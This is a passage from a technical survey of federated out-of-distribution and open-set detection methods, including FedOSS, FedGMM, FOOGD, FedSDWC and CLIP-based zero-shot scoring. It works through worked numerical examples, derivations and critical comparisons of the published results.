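FedOSS moves the feature vector $z$, rather than the image, across the decision boundary, which saves computation. Suppose a model has one feature and gives pneumonia a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so the boundary is at 0. With a step size of 1, a pneumonia scan at 0.4 moves to about 0 after one step and to −0.5 after two. FedOSS labels the result "unknown" and trains the main classifier on it.

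But if tuberculosis is the only other class, everything below 0 is tuberculosis. The formula pushes a sample out of its own class without steering it towards a gap between classes, so the resulting outlier can land among real samples of another known disease. The model would then learn to reject some tuberculosis scans. Zhu and colleagues guard against a related problem by leaving out the pneumonia output when they compute the loss for an outlier made from a pneumonia scan. This keeps outliers that still look like pneumonia from training the model to reject pneumonia, but it doesn't protect tuberculosis.

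One client may have only a few boundary samples, so FedOSS also combines outliers across the federation. For every known class, each client computes the mean and covariance of the outliers it made from that class. The server combines these with the exact rule that Zhu and colleagues proved, and sends one Gaussian per class back to the clients. The clients draw extra outliers from the Gaussian's low-density region, because a Gaussian fitted to points around a class can have its peak on the class itself. For example, if a class lies at 0 and its outliers lie at −3 and 3, their mean is 0, and samples drawn from the middle would be ordinary members of the known class labelled "unknown".

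### FedOSS on medical images

Zhu and colleagues tested FedOSS on 17,092 microscope images of blood cells, 10,662 endoscopy images of the digestive tract, and 1,743 three-dimensional images of organs cropped from CT scans. They held some classes out of training and used them as unknowns in testing. In all experiments, they split the known classes among clients at α = 0.5.

Zhu and colleagues compared FedOSS with FedMix, a federated method, and with centralised open-set methods that they ran in a federation. SSB is an ordinary classifier with more careful training, CAC measures distances to a reference point for each class, and OVRN trains a separate yes-or-no output for each class. PROSER is the blending method that FedPD also uses. The table compares FedOSS with some of these methods by accuracy or F1. F1 combines the share of a class's members that a model finds with the share of its predictions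 of that class that are correct. Both measures include "unknown" as a class.

| Images | Clients | Known classes | Unknown classes | Lead of FedOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2.0 points of F1 over SSB |
| Blood cells | 8 | 3 | 5 | 8.1 points of accuracy over CAC |
| Endoscopy | 16 | 6 | 3 | 2.2 points of F1 over PROSER |
| Endoscopy | 16 | 6 | 9 | 3.4 points of F1 over OVRN |
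| Organs | 8 | 7 | 4 | 2.2 points of accuracy over PROSER |
| Organs | 8 | 4 | 7 | 26.6 points of accuracy over PROSER |

The last lead is large because PROSER's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 51.8%, while FedOSS's fell only from 80.4% to 78.3%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that FedOSS copes better with many unknown classes. In the blood-cell and organ tests, however, the number of known classes fell as the number of unknown classes rose, which makes the classification part of the task easier. The endoscopy tests kept six known classes throughout. With three unknown classes, FedOSS recognised 83.5% of unknown images, compared with 2.8% for an ordinary softmax classifier. With nine, the figures were 66.2% and 9.3%, so FedOSS still labelled about a third of unknown images as known findings.

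In the endoscopy tests, training on pushed boundary samples raised accuracy by 9.8 points with three unknown classes and by 11.8 with nine. The combined Gaussians added another 4.7 points with nine. Zhu and colleagues also tried replacing the disagreement between clients with a measure that needs only one model, the gap between the probability of the true class and that of the most likely other class. With three unknown classes, the replacement lowered FedOSS's accuracy by 9.0 points. This is good evidence that comparing clients helps, at least at this level of skew.

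None of the results use AUROC, and the two methods count different classes as known, so these results can't be set beside FOSTER's.

### How different should the clients be?

The two methods rely on different kinds of unevenness, and each has trouble where the other should work well.

| Clients' data | FOSTER | FedOSS |
|---|---|---|
| All clients hold similar shares of every class | No missing classes, so no outliers | Classifiers mostly agree, so few boundary samples |
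| All clients hold every class, in uneven shares | No missing classes, so no outliers | Disagreement can mark unusual samples |
| Clients hold different classes | Other clients' classes supply the outliers | Disagreement mostly reflects which classes each client has |
| The same classes look different from client to client | Small gain on DomainNet | Unusual-looking samples can pass for boundary samples |

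If cats, dogs, trucks and ships are spread over all clients, no client is missing a class, so FOSTER reduces to FedAvg with a personalised head. FedOSS can still use boundary cases, such as a cat that half the clients' models misclassify as a dog. If client A has only cats and dogs and client B has only trucks and ships, FOSTER has two missing classes to use as outliers for each client, but FedOSS would wrongly treat ordinary trucks as boundary cases.

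Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that feature shift causes a similar fault. A typical pneumonia scan from an unusual scanner may confuse the other hospitals' classifiers without being close to any class boundary. The researchers suggest aligning the clients' features first, but didn't test this. They tested only one level of label skew, α = 0.5. At that level, the clients' class shares are uneven enough for their classifiers to disagree, but most clients still have some examples of most classes, and these conditions suit FedOSS best.

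Hospitals often fall between these cases. They may share a list of common diseases while a few specialise in rare ones. Neither paper tests such a mixture, and combining the methods would require deciding whether a rare disease seen at another hospital should count as known.

### Unknowns far from every known class

FOSTER and FedOSS both train on outliers that lie between or around known classes. A neural network's final layer can't guarantee that a model trained to reject these outliers will also reject every input farther away.

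The final layer computes the logit for class $c$ as $w_c^\top z + b_c$. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a change $u$ in the features has no effect on any probability if

$$(w_c - w_j)^\top u = 0 \quad \text{for all classes } c \text{ and } j$$

FedOSS's experiments use at most seven known classes plus the unknown one, so there are at most seven independent differences between the outputs. For two-dimensional images it uses ResNet-18, which normally ends in 512 features, so at least 505 independent directions satisfy the equation. A feature vector can move any distance in those directions and keep the same label with the same confidence. For a FOSTER client with three outputs, only two independent directions affect the MSP.

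Training on outliers can change which feature directions affect the final layer's output, but not how many. A model therefore rejects a distant image only if the feature extractor happens to map it to a region where the final layer's prediction is uncertain, and FOSTER's outlier loss doesn't train the extractor to do this. The Mahalanobis score measures distance in every direction, which is one reason to use it alongside outlier training.

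The experiments support part of this worry. FOSTER improved detection of textures and scenes, so its outliers helped with images unlike those of any client. But textures remained its weakest set, with an AUROC of 84.6%, and the gains didn't consistently grow or shrink with how different the images looked. The FedOSS experiments provide no evidence either way, because they didn't test images unrelated to the known classes, such as a photograph of a hand given to the blood cell classifier. The unknown blood cells came from the same microscope collection as the known ones, and the unknown endoscopy images and organs also came from the same collections as their known counterparts. Zhu and colleagues focused on the region near the known classes because nobody can synthesise every unknown class.

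*PD-FedOS* (2026), a federated method for diagnosing aircraft engine faults, does not use synthetic outliers. It represents each known fault by a prototype and rejects measurements too far from all of them. In tests on two datasets, it was more accurate than six other methods. Distance-based rejection handles inputs far from the known data more naturally, provided that their features are also far from the prototypes. It is less obviously suited to unknowns close to a known class. In one such case, blood cells with three unknown classes, FedOSS beat the prototype method CAC by 5.3 points of F1.

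A server could also supply outliers from outside the federation. In the 2022 method *FedOS*, the "unknown" images come from a generator trained on part of Tiny ImageNet. These images can represent classes that no client has, but they can also overlap with known classes. Tiny ImageNet includes cats and frogs, so a client with cats might learn to label some of them unknown. FedOS removes the "unknown" output before deployment because it aims to improve classification. Its experiments therefore don't measure detection, although the same generator could have been used to train a detector.

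### Diffusion models and newer generators

Most recent work on synthetic outliers uses diffusion models, which create images by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. A model trained on a large public collection can generate detailed images of things that no client has photographed. Because the outliers are images, they can be used to train the feature extractor as well as the final layer.

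*BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses an idea close to FedOSS, but with all the training data in one place. It finds the known samples nearest to a class boundary, pushes their features across it, and uses a diffusion model to turn the new features into images. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, its average FPR95 was 10.7%, compared with 40.3% for the best earlier method. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reaches the boundary by repeatedly redrawing a known image, guided by a detection score such as energy.

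*GOOD* (2025) uses an existing classifier to steer an existing diffusion model towards images that are unlikely under the known data, both in their pixels and in their features. Neither model needs further training. The paper notes that the pretrained diffusion model may limit how varied the outliers can be, which matters for distant unknowns. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) trains a traffic-scene detector with generated objects so that it learns to locate unfamiliar objects and give them a single "OOD" label. All four methods are centralised.

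Researchers in federated learning also use generators, but to make more examples of known classes. In *Federated Learning for Diffusion Models* (2025), clients send the server diffusion models trained on their own data, and the server uses images these models generate to correct the shared model after each round. In *Diffusion Federated Dataset*, Hahn and Lee (2025) keep the clients' diffusion models separate and use them together to generate each sample, because averaging their weights often fails when client data differ.

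*FederatedFactory* (2026) deals with the extreme case in which each client has a single class, which is also where FOSTER has the most missing classes to use. Averaging classifiers fails in this case because no client learns to tell two classes apart. Instead, the clients exchange generators once. A classifier trained on the generated images matched one trained on the pooled real data, and the exchange needed 99.4% less communication than conventional federated training. The paper doesn't use its images as outliers, but a generator trained on real trucks should give client A far better outliers than one that learned about trucks only from a final layer.

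Two methods require much less from clients. In *Training-Free Domain Generation for One-Shot Federated Learning with Server-Side Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2026), each client makes one small upload, and the server uses a diffusion model, without further training, to produce images that match the client's data. In *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026), clients turn their images into short vectors with a fixed encoder and send only statistics for each class. The server adds random noise to protect privacy, recovers a Gaussian for each class, draws new vectors from it and decodes them into images.

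That second procedure already contains most of what a federated version of VOS would need. The server has Gaussians that cover every client's data and a decoder that turns vectors into images. If the server sampled only from the tails of the Gaussians, it would produce outlier images near every class in the federation, without requiring clients to lack classes or disagree about them. However, the noise would blur the tails, especially for classes with few samples.

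## Can clients model the whole federation's data without pooling it?

A detector can also work without outliers. It can estimate how common different feature vectors are among the known data, then reject any input whose features fall where known data are rare. In a federation, the estimate should cover every client's data. If client $k$ holds a share $w_k$ of the data and its features have density $p_k(z)$, the federation's density is

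$$p(z) = \sum_k w_k\,p_k(z)$$

The Mahalanobis score uses a simple version of this idea, with one Gaussian per class. FedGMM (2023) fits a more flexible mixture of Gaussians. FOOGD (2024) trains a neural network to predict the gradient of the log density, which points in the direction where the density rises fastest.

Suppose clients A and B have the same number of samples, and their features follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means of −4 for A and 4 for B. The federation's density is about 0.2 at $z = 4$ but only 0.0001 at $z = 0$, halfway between the means. A detector for the whole federation should accept inputs near −4 and 4 and reject inputs near 0.

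### Fitting a Gaussian mixture across clients

FedGMM builds on *Federated Multi-Task Learning under a Mixture of Distributions* (2021), which assumes that each client's data are a mixture of a few underlying distributions. All clients share these components, but each client has its own mixture weights. That earlier method, FedEM, also assumes that inputs look alike at every client and that only the relation between inputs and labels differs. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Federated Learning under Mixture of Distributions*, dropped this second assumption and modelled the inputs with Gaussians:

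$$p_c(x) = \sum_m \pi_c(m)\,\mathcal{N}(x;\,\mu_m,\Sigma_m)$$

Here $\pi_c(m)$ is the weight that client $c$ gives to component $m$. FedGMM also learns several shared classifiers, but it needs only the Gaussians to detect unfamiliar inputs.

The clients fit the mixture by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. First, each client calculates the probability that each component produced each of its samples. If two equally weighted components have means −1 and 1 and variance 1, a sample at 2 belongs to the second with 98% probability. The client then computes a new mean and covariance for each component, weighting each sample by these probabilities. Client A's samples would pull the first component towards −4, and client B's would pull the second towards 4.

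Each client sends the server its means and covariances, along with the total probability $\gamma_c(m)$ that its samples assign to each component. The server averages them:

$$\mu_m = \frac{\sum_c \gamma_c(m)\,\mu_{m,c}}{\sum_c \gamma_c(m)}, \qquad \Sigma_m = \frac{\sum_c \gamma_c(m)\,\Sigma_{m,c}}{\sum_c \gamma_c(m)}$$

The formula for the means gives exactly the same result as EM on pooled data, but the formula for the covariances doesn't because, as with the Mahalanobis score, averaging local covariances leaves out the distance between the clients' means. Components can therefore become too narrow under feature shift, which would lower the density assigned to familiar inputs. The server could fix this by applying the exact rule that Zhu and colleagues proved for FedOSS, with $\gamma_c(m)$ in place of the sample counts.

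The convergence proof for FedGMM avoids the problem by fixing every covariance to the identity matrix, so it doesn't cover the averaged covariances. It shows that updating the means and weights never lowers the likelihood of the training data. The likelihood therefore converges, though possibly at a poor local solution, as is usual with EM.

FedGMM scores a new input by computing its density under the shared Gaussians, using mixture weights combined from all clients. In the two-client example, client A would accept an input at 4 because client B has similar data. If client A used its own weights instead, it would reject the input. A fitted mixture could therefore support either definition of a known class, although Wu and colleagues tested only the federation-wide one.

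### FedGMM's detection test

The main result is an AUROC of 99.2% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, compared with 86.0% for FedEM and 66.6% for FedAvg. But the "novel" images were known digits that Wu and colleagues had shrunk to half size, rotated by 90 degrees and mirrored. The test therefore measures detection of covariate shift and gives little evidence about detecting new classes.

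A second experiment did include a new class, the digit 1, which was left out of training. Fifty clients trained on 500 images each. Wu and colleagues reported, from a plot, that the density separated images of 1 from the other digits, but they gave no AUROC. The same plot includes known digits with wrong labels, which FedGMM identified from the probability of the label given the image. This check could help find labelling errors, but it can't be used on a new scan that has no label.

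The first test also compares the methods in a way that favours FedGMM. The other methods used MSP, and for personalised methods the score was the highest confidence of any client's model, so one overconfident client could make an unfamiliar image look familiar. In the general set-up, the Gaussians receive features from a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, while the classifiers start from raw images. If the MNIST test used the same set-up, part of FedGMM's lead could come from better features.

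*Federated Gaussian Mixture Models* (2025) describes FedGenGMM, a later method that needs only one exchange between clients and server. Each client fits its own mixture by ordinary EM, and the server generates data from these mixtures and fits a global mixture to it. Clients can choose different numbers of components, so weaker devices can fit simpler models. In anomaly detection with 20 to 320 clients, FedGenGMM performed nearly as well as a model trained on pooled data and at least as well as distributed versions of EM. Like other anomaly detection results, these don't show how well the method would separate many known classes from a new one.

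### Learning the density gradient

Gaussian mixtures can describe complicated data only with many components. Liao and colleagues designed FOOGD to avoid choosing a particular form for the density. A flexible density can be written as $p(z) = e^{g(z)}/Z$, where a neural network could compute $g$ but the constant $Z$ requires adding up $e^{g}$ over the whole feature space. Taking the gradient of the log density removes this constant:

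$$\nabla_z \log p(z) = \nabla_z g(z) - \nabla_z \log Z = \nabla_z g(z)$$

FOOGD therefore trains a second network, the density model $s_\theta$, to output the gradient directly. This model works on the classifier's features, which are much smaller than images.

Clients don't know the true gradient, so they use denoising score matching. They add random noise to a feature vector, $\tilde z = z + \sigma v$, where $v$ comes from a standard normal distribution, and train the density model to point back towards the original:

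$$\ell_{\text{DSM}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left\lVert s_\theta(\tilde z,\sigma) + \frac{v}{\sigma}\right\rVert^2$$

If the original feature is 2, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $v$ is 1, the noisy feature is 2.5 and the target is −2. The same noisy value could have come from many originals, so the density model's best prediction is the average target. That average is the density gradient of the noisy data, which is close to that of the original data when $\sigma$ is small.

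This training gives little guidance in places with few features, such as the gap between two clusters. FOOGD therefore also generates features from the density model and compares them with real ones. It starts from random points $z^0$ and moves them by Langevin sampling:

$$z^t = z^{t-1} + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,s_\theta(z^{t-1},\sigma) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,w^t$$

Each step moves a point towards higher density and adds fresh noise $w^t$, so the points spread out around a peak instead of all landing on it. With an accurate density model and enough small steps, the generated points should have nearly the same distribution as the real features.

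The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far the generated features $u$ are from the real features $z$:

$$\ell_{\text{MMD}} = \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,u)] + \mathbb{E}[k(u,u')]$$

The kernel $k(a,b) = e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/h}$ is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. (The FOOGD paper omits the minus sign, probably a misprint, since it calls the kernel Gaussian.) Suppose half the real features are −4 and half are 4, but all the generated ones are 4. The three averages are then about 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the loss is 0.5 − 1 + 1 = 0.5. If the generated features were also split evenly, the loss would be zero.

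The density model's full loss is $(1-\lambda_m)\,\ell_{\text{DSM}} + \lambda_m\,\ell_{\text{MMD}}$. In a two-dimensional illustration, $\lambda_m = 0.1$ gave a tighter fit than score matching alone, while MMD alone made the generated points collapse towards the average of the data. The main experiments used $\lambda_m = 0.5$.

### One round of FOOGD

At the start of each round, every client receives the current classifier and density model. For each batch of images, the client updates the density model with the feature extractor frozen, then updates the extractor with the density model frozen. The server averages the clients' copies of each network, as in FedAvg. It never receives individual features, although the density model contains some information about them.

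A second module in the extractor's update helps the classifier handle images whose appearance has changed. The client alters each image, then uses the density model to push the altered images' features toward the distribution of the originals' features. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, this module raised accuracy on images with altered brightness from 70.8% to 73.7%.

After training, FOOGD rejects an input if the norm of its density gradient exceeds a threshold:

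$$\lVert s_\theta(f(x)) \rVert > -\tau$$

Here $f(x)$ is the input's feature vector and $\tau$ is a negative threshold. For client B's data alone, the density gradient is $-(z-4)$, so its norm is the distance from the mean. The norm is 0 at $z=4$ and 5 at $z=9$. In this simple case, FOOGD's score ranks inputs in the same order as the Mahalanobis score.

### Two ways the gradient can mislead

With two clients, the density gradient of the whole federation is

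$$\nabla_z \log p(z) = -z + 4\tanh(4z)$$

Client A's gradient is $-(z+4)$ and client B's is $-(z-4)$, so their average is $-z$. That is the gradient of a normal distribution centred on 0, where neither client has any data.

| Feature $z$ | Federation's density | Federation's true gradient | Average of the clients' gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 2.0 | −2 |
| 4 | 0.199 | almost 0 | −4 |
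| 6 | 0.027 | −2.0 | −6 |

Averaging the gradients makes client B's most typical input, at 4, look unusual. The detector would need a threshold of about 5.6 to accept 95% of known inputs. It would then accept everything between −5.6 and 5.6, and an input at 0 would look more familiar than almost all of the known data.

The correct combination gives each client's gradient a weight that depends on the input:

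$$\nabla_z \log p(z) = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,p_k(z)}{p(z)}\,\nabla_z \log p_k(z)$$

At $z = 4$, nearly all the weight goes to client B because client A has almost no data there. But these weights depend on the clients' densities, which gradient models don't provide. With Gaussian mixtures, the densities are available, so a server can add them.

The other problem would remain even with a perfect density model. The federation's true gradient is 0 at $z = 0$ because the contributions from client A's and client B's data cancel there. The norm test therefore accepts an input at 0, although the density there is about 1,500 times lower than at 4. With the true gradient and a threshold of 1.96, which accepts 95% of known inputs, this error affects only inputs within about 0.15 of 0. A detector that used the density itself would reject these inputs.

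FOOGD's experiments don't test for such a blind spot. Their unknown images are house numbers, textures and scenes, which probably lie outside the known classes rather than between them. Unfamiliar kinds of animals or vehicles would make a better test.

### Averaging weights is different from averaging gradients

FOOGD averages the density models' weights, not their outputs, so the calculation with $-z$ doesn't describe it exactly. If clients took only one small step between averages, the combined step would reduce the loss for the whole federation. Score matching averages its loss over samples, so it doesn't matter which client holds a sample. The same is true of MMD in this setting, because bringing the generated features closer to each client's data on average also brings them closer to the combined data. With such small steps, both losses would therefore lead towards the federation's true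 gradient.

With more local training, the density models can drift apart as classifiers do. In a simple density model, $s(z) = a - bz$, averaging weights gives the same result as averaging outputs. Client A would learn $a = -4$ and $b = 1$, client B would learn $a = 4$ and $b = 1$, and the server would get $-z$ again. A neural network can represent both clusters at once and starts each round from shared weights, so it may avoid this failure. FOOGD's clients make five passes over their data between averages, so their models could still drift somewhat.

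Liao and colleagues derived a bound on the error of the global density model:

$$\lVert s_\theta(z) - \nabla_z \log p(z)\rVert^2 \le \frac{v^\top v}{\sigma^2} - \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla_z \log p(z)\rVert^2\big] + \frac{|\mathcal{D}|}{B}\,C$$

Here $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of samples, $B$ is the batch size and $C$ bounds the MMD at the start of training. The proof represents the global model as an average of the clients' outputs, which isn't how FOOGD combines them. It also assumes that all clients reach the same optimum and that this optimum matches the federation's density gradient exactly, which would already make the error zero. The assumption fails in the two-client example because the clients have different best models.

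The bound is also loose. In one dimension with $\sigma = 0.1$, the first term averages 100 and the second is about 1 for the two clients, so the bound allows a squared error of about 99 even without the last term. The averaged gradient at $z = 4$ has a squared error of only 16, so the bound doesn't rule out the failure in the example and gives no guarantee about detection with uneven clients.

### FOOGD's results

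In the 2024 experiments, FOOGD had a higher AUROC than all competing methods at every level of label skew. The table shows the results with FedAvg, using cropped scenes (LSUN-C) as the unknown images. The competing methods used MSP.

| Known images | α | FedAvg AUROC (%) | Best competing AUROC (%) | FOOGD AUROC (%) | FOOGD FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 58.1 | 86.2 (FedATOL) | 91.2 | 35.3 |
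| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 84.2 | 93.5 (FedATOL) | 96.5 | 17.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 85.4 | 95.3 (FedATOL) | 97.8 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 67.2 | 81.6 (FedATOL) | 91.4 | 36.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 70.9 | 79.3 (FedATOL) | 86.4 | 55.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 70.6 | 75.9 (FedLN) | 84.0 | 57.7 |

On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, FOOGD also had a higher average AUROC over all five sets of unknown images, at 90.4% compared with 67.9% for FedAvg. Its lead was much smaller on TinyImageNet, where it reached 95.2% and FedATOL reached 94.9%.

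If uneven clients made the averaged density model unreliable, detection should get worse as clients become more uneven (lower α). It does on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 FOOGD detects best when clients are most uneven. With FedRoD's personal classifiers in place of FedAvg, its AUROC on CIFAR-100 is 86.1% at α = 0.1, 89.6% at α = 0.5 and 80.5% at α = 5. Liao and colleagues don't explain these patterns. The results give no clear sign that averaging the density models fails under label skew, but they also don't isolate the effect of averaging. Isolating it would require a density model trained on pooled features from the same extractor.

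### Where the improvement comes from

FOOGD changes both the classifier's training and the detection score. To separate their effects, Liao and colleagues trained a density model on top of an unchanged FedAvg network. They also removed the density-matching and generalisation modules one at a time. The last column below gives the share of FOOGD's improvement over MSP that the new score achieves on the unchanged network.

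| Known images | α | New score only, AUROC (%) | No density matching, AUROC (%) | No generalisation module, AUROC (%) | Full FOOGD, AUROC (%) | Share from the new score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 91.2 | 92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 95.8 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.5 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 82.9 | 89.3 | 91.1 | 91.4 | 65 |
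| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 77.3 | 84.7 | 85.2 | 86.4 | 41 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 77.1 | 83.2 | 82.8 | 84.0 | 48 |

On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement comes from replacing MSP with the norm of the density gradient. At α = 0.1, this raises AUROC from 58.1% to 88.5% without changing the classifier. This fits the earlier evidence that much of the damage from label skew is in the final layer. On CIFAR-100, changes to training matter more and account for over half of the improvement at α = 0.5 and 5.

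Liao and colleagues write that the density model alone improves detection only slightly, and that removing the density-matching module leaves no ability to detect unknown images. Yet the variant without that module has an AUROC of 88.9% on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1 and 97.1% at α = 5. If this variant keeps the generalisation module, which needs the density gradient, it must still contain some density model. It may use score matching without the MMD term, in which case Langevin sampling and MMD would add only 0.7 to 2.3 points of AUROC.

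On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, the variant without the generalisation module classified 73.2% of known images correctly, compared with 68.0% for FedAvg. This gap is also puzzling, because the extractor stays frozen while the density model trains, so without the generalisation module the classifier should train exactly as in FedAvg. The variants may differ in another way, such as training on the altered images, so the smaller differences in the table can't be credited to a single module.

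MSP is also a weak baseline for judging the new score. Liao and colleagues compared several scores on CIFAR-10 using FedRoD, including ASH, a post-hoc score that removes most of an input's activations inside the network before computing the energy.

| Score | AUROC, α = 0.1 (%) | AUROC, α = 0.5 (%) | AUROC, α = 5 (%) | FPR95, α = 0.1 (%) | FPR95, α = 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.0 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 48.0 | 36.1 |
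| ASH | 89.6 | 92.1 | 93.1 | 51.1 | 38.8 |
| FOOGD | 91.8 | 94.2 | 96.3 | 33.0 | 18.9 |

ASH comes within 2 to 3 points of FOOGD's AUROC without a density model or any extra communication. FOOGD has a much larger advantage in FPR95, where ASH does slightly worse than MSP. The comparison may favour FOOGD, since the MSP figures almost exactly match those of FedRoD without FOOGD's training. If ASH also ran on that network, part of FOOGD's lead comes from its training rather than its score.

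### FedSDWC models the data but detects with softmax

FedSDWC (2025) also builds a model of the clients' data, but mainly to make classification more reliable when appearances change. Huang and colleagues split an image's features into a stable part $x_s$, such as the shape of a dog, and a variable part $x_z$, such as the grass behind it. They assume the split is imperfect and the variable part still contains some information about the class. FedSDWC therefore lets the variable part weakly influence the stable part's hidden causes.

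To keep this influence weak, clients add random noise to the variable part during training and penalise any change in the predicted class probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ic}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(y\mid x_s,x_z)\,\big\Vert\,q(y\mid x_s,\,x_z + a\epsilon)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}$ measures the difference between the two predictions, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $a$ sets its strength. The loss rises if the predicted probability of "dog" drops when only the background features change. Small networks also estimate the distributions of the hidden causes as Gaussian mixtures, and the server averages the clients' models with FedAvg.

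FedSDWC rejects unknown images using MSP, which it computes from the classifier's output rather than from these distributions, so any improvement in detection comes from training a better classifier. Its detection tables leave out FOOGD, although its accuracy tables include it. The two papers use the same datasets, number of clients and type of network, so their published figures allow a rough comparison. The baselines they share have matching figures, so the CIFAR results below appear to use the same cropped scenes.

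| Known images | α | FedSDWC AUROC (%) | FedAvg with FOOGD, AUROC (%) | FedSDWC FPR95 (%) | FedAvg with FOOGD, FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 88.8 | 91.2 | 32.6 | 35.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 90.9 | 96.5 | 30.7 | 17.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 91.3 | 97.8 | 29.7 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 79.2 | 91.4 | 61.1 | 36.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 79.8 | 86.4 | 60.6 | 55.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 79.5 | 84.0 | 58.9 | 57.7 |
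| TinyImageNet | not given | 96.8 | 95.2 | 25.5 | 22.2 |

FOOGD has a higher AUROC than FedSDWC in every CIFAR setting, by 2 to 12 points, while FedSDWC leads by 1.5 points on TinyImageNet. The results are closest on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, where FOOGD has the better AUROC (90.4% against 88.1%) and FedSDWC has the better FPR95 (35.6% against 38.0%), averaged over all five sets of unknown images.

At that setting, FedSDWC classifies 94.4% of known images correctly, compared with 75.1% for FedAvg with FOOGD. But FedSDWC's accuracy rises as clients' data become more uneven, as it does for personalised models tested on each client's own mix of classes. FOOGD combined with FedRoD is therefore a closer comparison. It reaches 93.5% accuracy, and its average AUROC of 92.2% and FPR95 of 29.5% are both better than FedSDWC's.

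FedATOL has a higher AUROC than FedSDWC on CIFAR-100 at α = 0.1 (81.6% against 79.2%), although Huang and colleagues describe FedSDWC's detection results as the best across datasets and skew levels. Their CIFAR-10 comparison at α = 0.5 and 5 does not include FedATOL, whose published AUROCs at those settings (93.5% and 95.3%) are also higher than FedSDWC's.

The weak causal link makes a modest difference. On CIFAR-10, FedSDWC's average AUROC over the five sets was 85.4% with no link between the two kinds of hidden causes, 85.9% with an ordinary link and 88.1% with the weak one. On textures, the ordinary link did best. Without a link, the average was still 17.5 points above FedAvg's, so most of the improvement must come from other parts of the training. FedSDWC's classifier could be combined with a density-based score, since FOOGD's ablation showed that MSP can miss a lot of information about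 unknown images.

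## Do pretrained vision-language models solve the problem?

Client A has no pictures of trucks, so the methods described so far had to get knowledge of trucks from other clients, as averaged weights, shared sums or a generator. A pretrained vision-language model is another source of this knowledge. It has learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, so it can often recognise a truck when given only the word "truck" and no example pictures. Most research on this approach uses CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021.

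### Comparing an image with names

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a vector. Pretraining brought each image's vector close to the vector of its caption. To classify an image, the user writes a short text prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose prompt vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector. The prompt vectors thus serve as a classifier's final layer (*CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, 2023).

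*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) introduced a detection score for such models, maximum concept matching (MCM). If $s_c(x)$ is the similarity between image $x$ and the prompt for class $c$, and $\tau$ is a temperature, the score is

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{s_c(x)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

MCM is MSP with similarities in place of logits. Suppose the known classes are cats, dogs, trucks and ships. A cat picture has a similarity of 0.26 with "cat" and 0.16 with each of the other names, while a frog picture has 0.27 with "cat" and 0.25 with each of the others. Top similarity alone would rank the frog as more familiar than the cat. At τ = 0.05, MCM gives the cat 0.71 and the frog 0.33, because the frog resembles all four names about equally. The 2022 paper found this pattern in real unknown images.

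MCM needs the names of the known classes but none of their images, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* calls such detectors zero-shot. The list of names determines which classes count as known. Client A could reject trucks by listing only cats and dogs, or accept them by listing all four classes, without retraining. A federation could therefore have a working detector before any client trained a model, if the clients agreed on a list and a threshold.

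### Sharing prompts instead of weights

CLIP's accuracy depends on how the prompts are worded. CoOp, a centralised method, replaces the words "a photo of a" with trainable vectors and leaves the class name and both encoders unchanged. PromptFL (2023) does this in a federation. Each client adjusts the vectors to classify its own images better, and the server averages them as FedAvg averages weights. With 16 vectors of 512 numbers each, a client sends 8,192 numbers per round instead of CLIP's roughly 150 million weights.

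However, tuning can make detection worse. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) found that some fine-tuned CLIP models detect unknown images less well than the untuned model. In centralised tests with ImageNet as the known data, *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* (2026) reports an average FPR95 of 42.8% for untuned CLIP with MCM, and 48.6% after CoOp had trained on one image per class. The effect varied by test set, with FPR95 rising from 30.9% to 53.5% on nature photographs but falling from 57.9% to 50.8% on textures.

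Federated tuning also harms calibration. In *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?*, Singha, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2025) tuned CoOp's prompts on CIFAR-100, first centrally and then across 100 clients at α = 0.5. Expected calibration error rose from 1.9% to 9.3%, and accuracy fell from 77.9% to 72.4%.

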